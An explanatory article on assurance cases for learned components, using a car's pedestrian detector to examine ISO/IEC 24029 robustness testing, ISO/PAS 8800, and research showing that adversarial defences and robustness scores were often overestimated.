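# Assurance cases for learned components when robustness standards are not yet validated

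## What is an assurance case, and what does a robustness test measure?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write them for weapons, reactors, medical devices and other products whose failure can kill people. If the argument is only about safety, they usually call it a safety case. Assurance cases are harder to write when the product contains a learned component, which is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell how a network will behave in fog, for example, by reading its millions of numerical weights, so developers test it. Many of these tests concern robustness, the ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs or conditions vary.

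Suppose a car has a forward-facing camera and a neural network that searches each frame for pedestrians. When the network finds one in the car's path, the car brakes without waiting for the driver. An engineer ran a published robustness test on this detector for the developer. The engineer collected 10,000 photographs with one pedestrian in each, altered a copy of every photograph with noise, blur or artificial fog, and counted how many pedestrians the detector found. It found 97% in the originals and 95% in the altered copies. The developer had decided beforehand to tolerate a drop of three percentage points, so the detector passed. (The figures are invented, but the procedure is ordinary.) The developer, however, needs a claim about how the detector performs on the road, in real fog and with pedestrians who were not in the photographs.

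A safety feature can reduce crashes overall and still make no difference in some conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared crash rates for cars with and without pedestrian braking in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). Equipped cars had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer that caused injury, but the researchers found no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Newer cars do better in the dark. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in track tests by the American motoring association AAA, night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025.

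### The parts of an assurance case

*Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) describes three elements of an assurance case. Claims are assertions that the case's author wants others to accept, typically about a property of the system. Evidence is whatever justifies a claim, such as test results, design documents, operating experience or a mathematical proof. Arguments connect the evidence to the claims. A claim such as "the detector is adequately safe" is too vague for any evidence to settle, so the case's author breaks it into narrower claims until each is precise enough for evidence to support or refute.

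For the pedestrian detector, a very small case might go like this:

- Top claim: the detector finds pedestrians early enough, and often enough, for the car to be acceptably safe on the roads for which the maker sells it.
- First sub-claim: it does so in clear conditions. The evidence is the 97% score on unaltered photographs.
- Second sub-claim: fog, blur and camera noise do not degrade it by more than a tolerable amount. The evidence is the robustness test.

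The robustness test supports the second sub-claim only if artificial fog affects the detector in much the same way as real fog, and the photographs resemble what the camera will see in service. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this kind of link between evidence and a claim a warrant. Here the evidence is a count that anyone can check, but the warrant is so far an assumption. A sceptical reviewer would challenge the warrant, perhaps by pointing out that real fog scatters headlight beams back into the lens and the artificial fog does not. Assurance engineers call a specific reason for doubt like this a defeater.

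Two notations for drawing such arguments are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, shows claims as rectangles, evidence as circles and the reasoning between claims as parallelograms, with other symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) puts a separate argument node between a claim and its support, and side claims attached to that node justify the step from support to claim.

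Neither notation ensures that an argument is sound. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference text from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), states that GSN documents an argument but does not establish its truth. In the core notation, a line from a claim to a piece of evidence represents the assertion that the evidence is sufficient. The author may attach a justification, but the diagram is complete without one, so the reason the evidence supports the claim can easily go unwritten.

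### Where developers have to write one

Driverless cars are the newest example. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to enter into force in January 2027. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the drafts, explains that a manufacturer must submit a safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence, and must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The drafters chose this approach deliberately. A session report published by GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired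 the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

Countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, including Japan and the EU's members, apply the rules as binding regulation. The United States and China belong to a 1998 agreement that lets each country decide whether to adopt them. The rules cover only systems that do all of the driving within their operating conditions, so they don't apply to the car in the example, which has a human driver and a braking aid. Its maker would write an assurance case because a customer, an assessor or the company's own safety process called for one.

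Other industries have used assurance cases for longer. Bloomfield and colleagues say that Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is common in defence, nuclear power and medicine. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* gives guidance on GSN and a simpler, related notation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has a technical specification on assurance cases for health software.

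### The conditions in which robustness has to hold

ISO (2025), a draft standard on statistical robustness tests, describes robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No test can cover every circumstance, so for a robustness claim to be usable, engineers have to specify the circumstances it covers.

A perturbation is a defined change to an input, such as added noise, fog or a deliberately chosen alteration. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, which developers describe through attributes with limits. ISO (2023), an earlier standard on mathematical proofs about neural networks, gives the example of a face detector whose domain might require faces at least 40 pixels square and more than 70% visible. For the pedestrian detector, the attributes might include vehicle speed, street lighting, rainfall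 and how much of the person a parked car hides.

The operational profile is how often each of those conditions occurs in service. It can change the overall miss rate even when the detector and the domain stay the same. If condition *c* makes up a share *p*(*c*) of encounters with pedestrians, and the detector misses a fraction *m*(*c*) of pedestrians in that condition, the overall miss rate is the sum of *p*(*c*) × *m*(*c*) over all conditions. For example, a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians on lit roads and 20% on unlit ones misses just under 2% overall on a test set with 5% unlit scenes. The same detector misses 6.7% in a rural district where 30% of encounters happen on unlit roads.

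ISO's draft gives a similar example, in which a speech recogniser is tested on equal numbers of men and women and then used by a group that is 80% male. The draft counts this as a form of out-of-domain robustness. Distinguishing a changed mix of users from untested conditions is more useful, because the remedies differ. A developer who knows the new mix can reweight the existing results, whereas untested conditions require new data.

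A test set that matches how often conditions occur can still underrepresent the most harmful ones. About three-quarters of the roughly 7,300 pedestrians who died on American roads in 2021 died at night, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. A test set that copied the daily mix of traffic would contain mostly daylight scenes, so it would provide the least evidence about performance during the hours when most of these deaths occur.

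### Four properties that share a name

Engineers use "robustness" for at least four different properties, and a detector can have one without the others.

Stability under small changes is the easiest to define. If *f*(*x*) is the network's output on input *x*, the network is stable at *x* within a distance η when *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *y* no further than η from *x*. ISO's standard on proofs gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "car". The network is stable if it still outputs "car" when the picture is rotated by up to five degrees. Software can sometimes prove this, but the proof covers only that photograph. Bloomfield and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which the output ought to stay constant, and they call the usual choices of η arbitrary. Stability also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a detector that misses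 a child in the original picture and in every altered copy is still stable.

The test in the running example compared two success rates, 9,700 pedestrians found against 9,500, which does not quite measure stability. The net loss of 200 could mean that the detector lost 200 pedestrians and gained none, or that it lost 500 and gained 300, which would suggest it is much more erratic.

Adversarial robustness is resistance to changes chosen deliberately rather than at random. The tester searches for the most damaging alteration, often by using the network's internal gradients to see which pixels matter, and then reports how often the network fails when the alteration stays below a fixed size. A detector may work correctly under thousands of random noise patterns and still fail on one designed pattern of the same size. How much this matters on the road is less clear. Bloomfield and colleagues point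 out that the standard mathematical measures of size match human vision poorly, and that an attacker has simpler options, such as covering up a stop sign.

Tests of performance in rare conditions inside the domain involve no altered images and no opponent. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested pedestrian braking for IIHS with different street lighting and dummy clothing. Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says* reports that they used three 2023 models at 25 miles per hour, with no road lighting and with two levels of it, and that two of the three cars struck the dummy in most runs. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) concludes that the reflective clothing people wear to be seen may make them harder for these systems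 to recognise. Three cars are too few to show how widespread the fault is, and AAA's later tests gave mixed results, from better avoidance with such clothing to a complete loss of detection. Still, a road worker in a reflective jacket at night is within a pedestrian detector's domain, and a test built from noise, blur and fog would not have included this case.

Outside the domain, the right behaviour may be different. If a maker designed the detector for city streets in a mild climate and an owner drives into a blizzard, nobody can reasonably require it to find 95% of pedestrians. The maker can instead require the system to recognise the out-of-domain input and warn the driver that automatic braking is unavailable. ISO's draft allows for this, and accepts a reliable handover to a human operator as one way to achieve robustness. A test of out-of-domain behaviour measures how well the system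 detects unfamiliar conditions, and the score may have little to do with how well the system detects pedestrians.

### Verification, validation and validated tests

Verification checks whether the component meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification and its tests suit the use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) treats these as separate stages and uses a pedestrian detector as one example. The vehicle-level requirement is that the detector identifies pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. Engineers turn this into a measurable requirement for the network, which is that the box it draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.

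Checking the detector's boxes against its specification is verification. Validation is needed to establish whether 50 metres is the right distance to specify. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers 50 metres in about four and a half seconds. At 60 miles per hour it takes less than two seconds, and hard braking on a dry road takes about 40 of those metres. At that speed, a detector that met its specification on every image could still leave almost no time to decide whether to brake.

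A validated test is repeatable, reproducible and predictive. It is repeatable if the same laboratory gets the same result when it tests the same component again, and reproducible if a second laboratory gets that result using the written procedure and its own equipment. It is predictive if components that score better in the test also do better at what the test stands for. In a test that uses software to add fog to images and then runs a person detector on them, repeatability is nearly automatic if the engineer keeps the altered images. Reproducibility is less certain, since two laboratories that each write their own fog software from the same instructions may produce rather different fog. Rerunning the test cannot show whether it is predictive. For that, someone has to measure how often each of several detectors with different scores misses people in real fog.

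IIHS has a rough comparison of this kind for darkness. In its track tests, braking performance fell sharply in the dark, and its crash records showed no benefit on unlit roads at night. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only darkness and complete cars on a physical track, so it doesn't support a test that adds artificial fog to photographs.

A robustness standard can be published, and a detector can pass its test, before anyone has shown that components that pass fail less often in service. ISO circulates a draft, national standards bodies comment and vote, and the text becomes a standard when enough of them approve it. The vote establishes only that experts agree on a procedure. ISO lists the vote on the draft for statistical robustness tests as closed and the document as still under development. Under that draft, each developer sets its own passing threshold and justifies it in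 writing. Bloomfield and colleagues gave the "lack of validated standards" as a reason why developers of autonomous systems could not justify safety by compliance alone. The carmaker in the example has to decide what to claim before its new detector has any record on the road.

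## What do the published robustness standards ask a developer to do?

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, written jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), contains the main international documents on testing neural networks for robustness. Part 1 (2021) is an overview. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which prove statements about a network mathematically. Part 3, still a draft, covers statistical methods, which run the network on data and count its errors, as the test of the pedestrian detector did. The series applies to any industry. Carmakers also have ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and focuses on the argument that surrounds the tests.

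### What a document's type signals

ISO publishes several types of document, and the type roughly indicates how settled the content is. An international standard, which ISO describes as its core product, gives rules or guidelines for an activity or its results. A technical specification covers work that is still developing, or on which members cannot yet agree a full standard. The document on assurance cases for health software is one. A technical report only provides information, such as a description of the state of the art. A publicly available specification (PAS) responds quickly to an urgent market need. It lasts six years at most, after which ISO converts it into an international standard or withdraws it.

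Part 1 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements for a developer to meet. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged in December 2023 as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), which is still a technical report. Part 2 is a full international standard. Part 3 is a draft international standard dated 8 December 2025, so any clause may still change. It was open for public comment in Greece until 27 March 2026, and the ISO members' vote closed on 28 April.

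Part 2 has the highest rank of the three, but ISO says in its introduction that the use of formal methods on neural networks is fairly recent and "still an active field of investigation".

### Part 1: a workflow and its limits

ISO/IEC (2021) sets out a six-step workflow. The developer states the robustness goals and their metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the outcomes, interprets the results and decides whether the network met the goals. The goals have to be precise. "Robust to inputs unlike the training data" is too vague, because a network could meet that goal completely or not at all depending on which inputs the tester picks.

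If the network fails, the developer returns to an earlier step and may add goals or change the metrics. This is sensible when the plan was faulty, but it also lets a developer replace a metric the network failed with one it passes. A reviewer who sees only the last round can't tell which happened. An assurance case that relies on this workflow should therefore include the failed rounds.

The overview sorts methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement, and a second evaluator may not reach the same result. According to ISO/IEC, each method provides only a partial indicator of robustness, and testing is unlikely to cover enough of the possible inputs to guarantee anything about performance. There is also no general way to establish that a dataset is relevant to the intended use, so this often depends on human judgement, supported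 by some techniques. This last limit is the most serious for the carmaker, because the relevance of 10,000 photographs to the road is part of the warrant and the overview gives no procedure for establishing it.

### Part 2: proving a property over a region

Formal methods can prove that a property holds for every input in a set too large to test exhaustively. For example, if each pixel in a million-pixel photograph may become one step brighter, become one step darker or stay the same, there are three to the power of a million possible pictures.

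ISO describes three steps. The engineer models the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement mathematically, and then runs software that tries to establish whether the function meets the requirement. For local stability at a photograph *x*, the requirement is the condition given earlier, *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *y* within a distance η of *x*, where distance might mean the largest change to any one pixel. Many networks compute a score for each possible label and output the label with the highest score. For these, the software can work with the margin, which is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other. If the margin stays above zero throughout the region, the label cannot change. The software has three possible results:

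- Proof: the margin is above zero everywhere in the region.
- Counterexample: the software has found a particular altered picture for which the output changes, and the engineer can look at it.
- Inconclusive: the software has found neither, usually because it ran out of time or because its estimate of the margin was too loose.

A formal method can fail to prove a property that is true. Suppose a toy network's margin is *u* − *v* + 0.1, where *u* and *v* are two units that both output the brightness of the same pixel, which can vary from 0.4 to 0.6. Since *u* and *v* are always equal, the margin is always 0.1 and the network is stable. A simple bounding method records only that *u* and *v* each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. It can't rule out *u* = 0.4 together with *v* = 0.6, which would give a margin of −0.1, so the result is inconclusive. More careful methods track the link between *u* and *v*,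 but this takes a great deal of computation on a network with millions of weights. ISO acknowledges that formal methods can be difficult to scale.

Say an engineer checks 1,000 photographs and gets 700 proofs, 60 counterexamples and 240 inconclusive results (again, invented figures). The detector is then stable on between 70% and 94% of these photographs. The engineer can't narrow the range without better software or more computing time, and shouldn't report the inconclusive cases as passes or failures.

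ISO distinguishes local properties like this one from global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. Global properties are practical when each input has its own meaning. For example, an aircraft collision-avoidance network might take in distances and speeds, and an engineer can write down the valid range of each. A single pixel has no such meaning, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values make up "a pedestrian in fog", so proofs about camera networks are mostly local, done one photograph at a time.

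Weather needs an extra step because the engineer must first express it as a formula the software can use. One crude formula for fog mixes every pixel with a uniform grey, from 0% to 30%. A proof could cover every mixture in that range, but it would hold only for fog as the formula describes it, which is why ISO calls such descriptions "proxy specifications". The warrant again has to address whether the proxy resembles the real condition.

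Part 2 also covers sensitivity (how far the output moves when the input changes), relevance (which inputs influence the output most) and reachability (whether a system the network controls can get into a given state, such as a collision). A pedestrian detector would need more than one of these properties because it decides whether a person is present and also draws a box around them. The decision should stay the same under small input changes, but the box may reasonably shift by a few pixels.

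Many developers may be unable to use any of this. In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) judge that the worst-case guarantees that Part 2 emphasises do not apply broadly to typical industrial uses. They study factory sensor data rather than camera images, but proofs are harder for camera images because they have far more inputs than most factory sensors.

### Part 3: the statistical procedure, step by step

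The draft of Part 3 is closer to what most developers already do. ISO's documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and much of the draft's procedure is required. The example below applies that procedure to the pedestrian detector, and all its figures are invented.

The developer describes the domain by documenting the intended conditions of use and their attributes. For the detector, these might be urban roads, speeds up to 40 miles per hour, and visibility of at least 100 metres.

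The developer works down from the domain to **name the perturbations** that could affect the input, and describes their type, variability and intensity. The description needs to be specific, such as "fog that reduces visibility to between 100 and 300 metres" rather than just "fog". Later, the developer also works up from failures seen in data, which may reveal perturbations that the first analysis missed.

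**Set the threshold in advance.** The developer fixes a tolerable drop, here three percentage points for each perturbation, and writes down the reasons.

The developer needs to build datasets that cover both normal and disturbed conditions. The normal data must represent the domain, and the test data should be independent of the training data in content, so that the detector isn't tested on a street corner that appears in its training data.

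The developer measures robustness to each perturbation separately where possible, then to meaningful combinations, such as fog with blur. The results for each part of the domain have to meet that part's own threshold.

That last requirement would have changed the verdict on the detector. The engineer pooled all the altered photographs and found a drop of two points, which was within the tolerance. Here is how the same totals might look when separated:

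| Perturbation | Photographs | Found in originals | Found in altered copies | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4,000 | 3,880 (97%) | 3,880 (97%) | 0 points |
| Blur | 4,000 | 3,880 (97%) | 3,840 (96%) | 1 point |
| Fog | 2,000 | 1,940 (97%) | 1,780 (89%) | 8 points |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 (97%) | 9,500 (95%) | 2 points |

The detector passes on noise and blur but fails badly on fog. The pooled figure didn't show this because only a fifth of the altered copies had fog.

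If engineers compress the network to fit the car's chip, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, they should check that it still meets the thresholds. Once the detector is on the road, the developer must regularly collect representative data and apply the same thresholds again, more often where the risk is higher. This is difficult because a picture from a real foggy road has no clear original to compare it with, as laboratory pictures do, so somebody has to establish how many pedestrians were in it. The draft also requires developers of networks that keep learning in service to assess each update on the old data as well as the new, which would catch a detector that had improved in snow but become worse in rain.

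### Two ways to build the contrast

The draft allows the developer to contrast normal and disturbed conditions in two ways, and they have opposite weaknesses.

Among other things, the draft asks developers to use minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the perturbation. An example is a photograph and a copy with software-generated fog. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the original but misses them in the copy, the added fog is the cause, since nothing else changed. However, real fog may affect the detector differently.

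The other is to use two separate sets, such as 10,000 photographs taken in clear weather and 600 taken in real fog. The sets may come from different places and differ in size, as long as the perturbation is the main difference between them. But foggy photographs may tend to come from country roads at dawn, so if the detector finds 97% of pedestrians in the clear set and 88% in the foggy one, some of the nine-point drop may be due to poor light.

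A developer could use both artificial and real fog. If artificial fog lowered the detector's score by eight points and real fog lowered it by nine, the agreement would give some support to the artificial version, although the similarity could be a coincidence. The draft calls for the developer to document and justify the choice of data, but doesn't require such a comparison.

### Drops, failure rates and rare failures

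The draft's measures include the performance drop and the failure rate. The performance drop is the success rate in normal conditions minus the success rate in disturbed ones. If the drop is below the threshold, the developer shall consider the system robust on that property. The failure rate is the share of individual test cases that fail a stated check. Suppose that in the fog test the detector missed 190 pedestrians it had detected in the originals but detected 30 it had previously missed. The net loss is 160 out of 2,000, so the performance drop is 8%. If a failure means missing a pedestrian detected in the originals, the failure rate is 190 out of 2,000, or 9.5%.

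A check that only compares the two outputs doesn't need labelled pictures, so the developer can run it on large amounts of road footage. However, it doesn't show whether the original output was right.

Neither rule is enough to support a safety claim. A detector that found 60% of pedestrians in clear pictures and 59% in altered ones would pass a three-point limit on the drop in detection rate, even though it misses too many pedestrians to be safe in a car. Neither rule requires an allowance for sampling error either, so a pass on 60 photographs counts the same as a pass on 60,000.

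For failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling, the draft suggests a method from reliability engineering. The engineer estimates the probability that a random perturbation changes the output and compares it with a critical probability fixed beforehand. If the true probability is one in a million, it would take about a million random trials to find a single failure. Multi-level splitting instead estimates the probability in stages. It first estimates how often a perturbation shrinks the margin to some modest level, then how often those perturbations shrink it further, and so on until the margin reaches zero and the output changes. Three stages with a probability of 1 in 100 each multiply to one in a million, and the engineer can estimate each stage from perhaps a few thousand trials. The result depends on how the software draws its random perturbations, which need not match how often disturbances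 occur on the road.

The draft also accepts measures of the network's own confidence as signs of robustness, such as low entropy, which means that the network puts nearly all its probability on one answer. This is weak evidence. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) points out that networks can be highly confident in outputs that break physical laws, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.

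### What the draft leaves open

The largest gap in the draft is the threshold. Developers must base it on the task, the domain, the specific use, existing knowledge and good practice, but the draft gives no figures and no method for deriving them. They must set the threshold before the assessment, which stops them from adjusting it to fit the result. However, a developer who sets none at the start may set one during design, after a baseline evaluation of the network's performance, when they already have a fair idea of which thresholds it would easily meet. A reviewer should ask when the developer chose the threshold and what they knew about the network at that point.

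Windmann and colleagues looked at several other, more general standards, including ISO's guidance on AI risk management, and found that they prescribe no concrete robustness metrics or test scenarios. They propose a card instead, for which developers vary the severity of each disturbance and plot how performance falls. For the detector, that would mean testing at several fog densities. The curve would show whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply at some density just inside the detector's domain, which a single average would not show.

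The draft recommends against setting a pass mark for two families of methods. Separability methods estimate the smallest change to an input that would alter the network's decision. If the margin for a photograph is 6, and the margin can fall by at most 3 for each unit of change to the picture, then no change smaller than 2 units can flip the decision. But the maximum rate of 3, called a Lipschitz constant, is only an estimate. Software samples points near the photograph and extrapolates from the steepest slopes it finds. If it missed a place where the slope is 12, the decision might flip after half a unit. Curvature methods assume that real data lie on a smooth surface within the much larger space of possible inputs. They measure how sharply the network bends that surface, and treat less bending as a sign of robustness. The draft recommends that developers use both kinds of results to compare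 models, and not "in isolation as an absolute assessment". A carmaker could use them to choose between two candidate detectors, but not to support a claim that the chosen one is robust enough.

The two-sentence clause on adversarial robustness gives the usual measure, the failure rate under perturbations below a fixed maximum size, and names some methods for producing them. The Fast Gradient Sign Method changes every pixel once, in the direction that should most increase the network's error, based on its gradients. Projected Gradient Descent takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the size limit after each. The clause also mentions "trace variation analysis", a technique from research into networks' inner workings, but doesn't explain how it would produce an altered image.

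The clause does not specify the maximum size of the perturbation, the number of search steps or how many times the tester should restart from a different point. These choices can decide the result. Suppose a single-step search makes the detector miss pedestrians in 12% of photographs, while a hundred-step search with ten restarts makes it miss them in 60% (invented figures). Both searches satisfy the clause. A search can only find failures that exist, so the rate it finds is a minimum. A low rate may mean that the detector is robust or that the search was weak. An assurance case that cites an adversarial test therefore has to describe how thorough the search was.

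### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for road vehicles

A carmaker can look for some of what is missing in ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024). This specification applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and concentrates on machine learning. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a failed chip or a programming error, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that are inadequate without any fault, such as a camera whose images are not clear enough in low sun. Pavlitska and colleagues note that neither older standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and they rate ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks among the documents they compared.

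Which standards apply depends on the component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the approach to a network that estimates a battery's remaining charge. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 were sufficient because no complex sensors were involved. The pedestrian detector relies on a camera to interpret the scene and triggers emergency braking, so its developer would also need ISO 21448.

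The August 2024 draft of the specification sets out principles for an assurance argument specific to each project, rather than a list of tests and pass marks (ISO, 2024). ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and is changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. One annex gives an example argument for a vehicle function, with places to attach reasons for confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. The carmaker could use one of these places to record why artificial fog is an adequate substitute for real fog, a reason that core GSN allows an author to omit.

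The order of work also differs from that in the 24029 series. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the developer begins with the assurance argument and the safety requirements before moving on to data and training. The sources of these requirements include the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers assign to the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses that appear in operation.

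This gives the threshold somewhere to come from. Suppose the vehicle-level analysis concludes that the detector may miss at most 5% of pedestrians in fog, counting each photograph as one encounter. The detector already misses 3% in clear conditions, which leaves room for a drop of two points. The engineer's tolerance of three points would have been too generous, whatever the test result. (These figures are invented too.)

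The calculation works only if somebody has produced the 5%. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already used the older standards to break the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into error rates and other targets for the AI component. The paper argues that the older standards don't provide such a breakdown for cars that drive themselves in some conditions while a human stays ready to take over. A braking aid is a simpler case because the driver remains responsible throughout, but its maker still has to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

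ISO/PAS 8800 is provisional. ISO published it in December 2024, so under the six-year limit it must become a full standard or lapse by the end of 2030. ISO's catalogue has listed the specification (ISO, 2024) as due for revision since 10 February 2026. If a carmaker starts work on a new detector now, the specification may well change before the car goes on sale.

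## How well do the standards' methods predict behaviour on new data?

Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Researchers have retested networks that did well in a published robustness test, using either a more thorough search for failures or previously unused photographs. Much of this work is on image classifiers, which output one label for a whole picture, although some newer studies use pedestrian detectors like the one in the example.

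### Deliberately chosen perturbations

An adversarial test counts only the failures that its search finds. At each step, the usual search uses the gradient to find which change to the picture lowers the margin fastest, and it continues until the margin reaches zero and the output changes. If the margin stays flat as the picture changes, or changes in thousands of tiny steps, the gradient gives no useful direction and the search stalls. The tester then records the network as robust, although a slightly different picture may fool it. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can happen by accident, for example when software rounds the pixel values before the network receives them.

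Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A defence is a change to a network, its training or its inputs that is supposed to make it harder to fool. Seven of the nine depended on masked gradients. The researchers worked around the masking, kept to the perturbation sizes in the original papers, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The six then labelled between 0% and 9% of pictures correctly, and the seventh 55%. (Some of the papers combined their defence with a second one, and these figures are for the defence alone.)

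The other two defences both used adversarial training, which means training the network on perturbed pictures until it labels them correctly. They scored 47% and 15% in the re-test, and the 47% did not contradict its developers' claims. A reader of the original papers could not have told which claims the re-test would contradict.

Testers responded by adapting their searches to the defence being tested. Almost nobody did this in 2017, but nearly everyone did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The researchers examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and overturned the results reported for all of them. Most gave no more protection than an ordinary network. The developers of twelve acknowledged the result, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply. The researchers needed no new techniques, so the original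 testers could have found the same failures. The thirteen were not a random sample, since the researchers picked them to illustrate different ideas, but they did not pick them for being easy to break.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective. They also tried to run the code from 211 papers on defences, and succeeded for 46 after a few hours' effort on each. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions, which doesn't make the papers wrong, but an assessor will often be unable to reproduce a robustness result from the literature.

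One remedy is a fixed suite of searches with no settings for the tester to get wrong. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that researchers have run the best-known suite, AutoAttack, on more than 50 models, and that it is the standard tool for RobustBench, a public benchmark of adversarial robustness. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had looked reliable did much worse under it. A carmaker that uses such a suite avoids the weakest searches, but Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences they studied, and that nobody can fully automate adapting the search to the defence. A good AutoAttack score is better evidence than a good score from a search the developer configured, but somebody who understands the network still has to try to break it.

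Tests outside such suites still vary in quality. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that many rely on mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets. If a test runs a thousand search steps per picture on one network and fifty on another, the second may look more robust for that reason alone.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent re-evaluation and the closest to the running example. Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested eleven defences for pedestrian detectors against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that a person wears or carries to hide from the detector. They used thirteen ways of making patches, eleven detectors and 94,000 images. Their main measure was average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding people and penalises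 false detections.

Without a defence, the detectors had an average score of 31. The best defence, NutNet, raised the average to 77, but its lowest score for any combination of patch and detector was 56. Another defence averaged 57 but scored only 6 in its worst case. An average over many attacks can hide a near-total failure against one of them, much as the pooled drop in the running example hid the failure in fog.

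Some earlier studies had judged these defences by how accurately they located the patch. Zheng and colleagues found that this was a poor guide, because the defence that located patches most accurately did not protect pedestrians best, and NutNet was only average at locating them. They also attacked each defence with patches designed to get past it, and these defeated several but not all of the defences.

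Scores also depended heavily on the choice of patch. One defence scored 67 against one family of patches and 8 against another. A second defence scored 4 on a family that was not in its training data, and 71 on the same family after the researchers retrained it on a wider variety of other patches. *AdROD* (2026), a study of detectors for driving, likewise found that adversarial training works against the attacks used in training but less well against different ones.

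The adversarial robustness clause in ISO's draft does not mention gradient masking or adapted searches. A reviewer can still look for the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. A many-step search should find at least as many failures as a single-step one, and a larger permitted perturbation should produce more failures. Random sampling should not find failures that the gradient search missed. If any check fails, the search is probably stuck and the score is too high. The draft names one single-step method and one many-step method, so a developer who runs both already has the data for the first check.

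### A score that a rounding step can fool

Because any search for failures might miss some, some researchers have tried to estimate robustness without searching. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, the best-known attempt. Like the separability methods in Part 3, CLEVER uses the steepest slope near a picture to estimate the smallest change that could alter the output. It estimates that slope by sampling gradients at random points and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

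Within months, Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, cautioned that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and described a simple way for CLEVER to fail. Suppose every pixel value is rounded to one of 255 levels before a fragile network receives it. The picture looks the same and the network is as fragile as before. But the network's output now changes only in jumps, and nearly every random sample falls between them, where the gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore rates the network as almost perfectly robust. In theory the method only applies to functions without such jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep slope has much the same effect.

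CLEVER's developers replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They argued that engineers who assess their own network know about the rounding step and can ignore it when they compute gradients. When they tried this on a 121-layer network with 100 photographs, the average score for the most likely of the wrong labels was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so the rounding no longer inflated the score.

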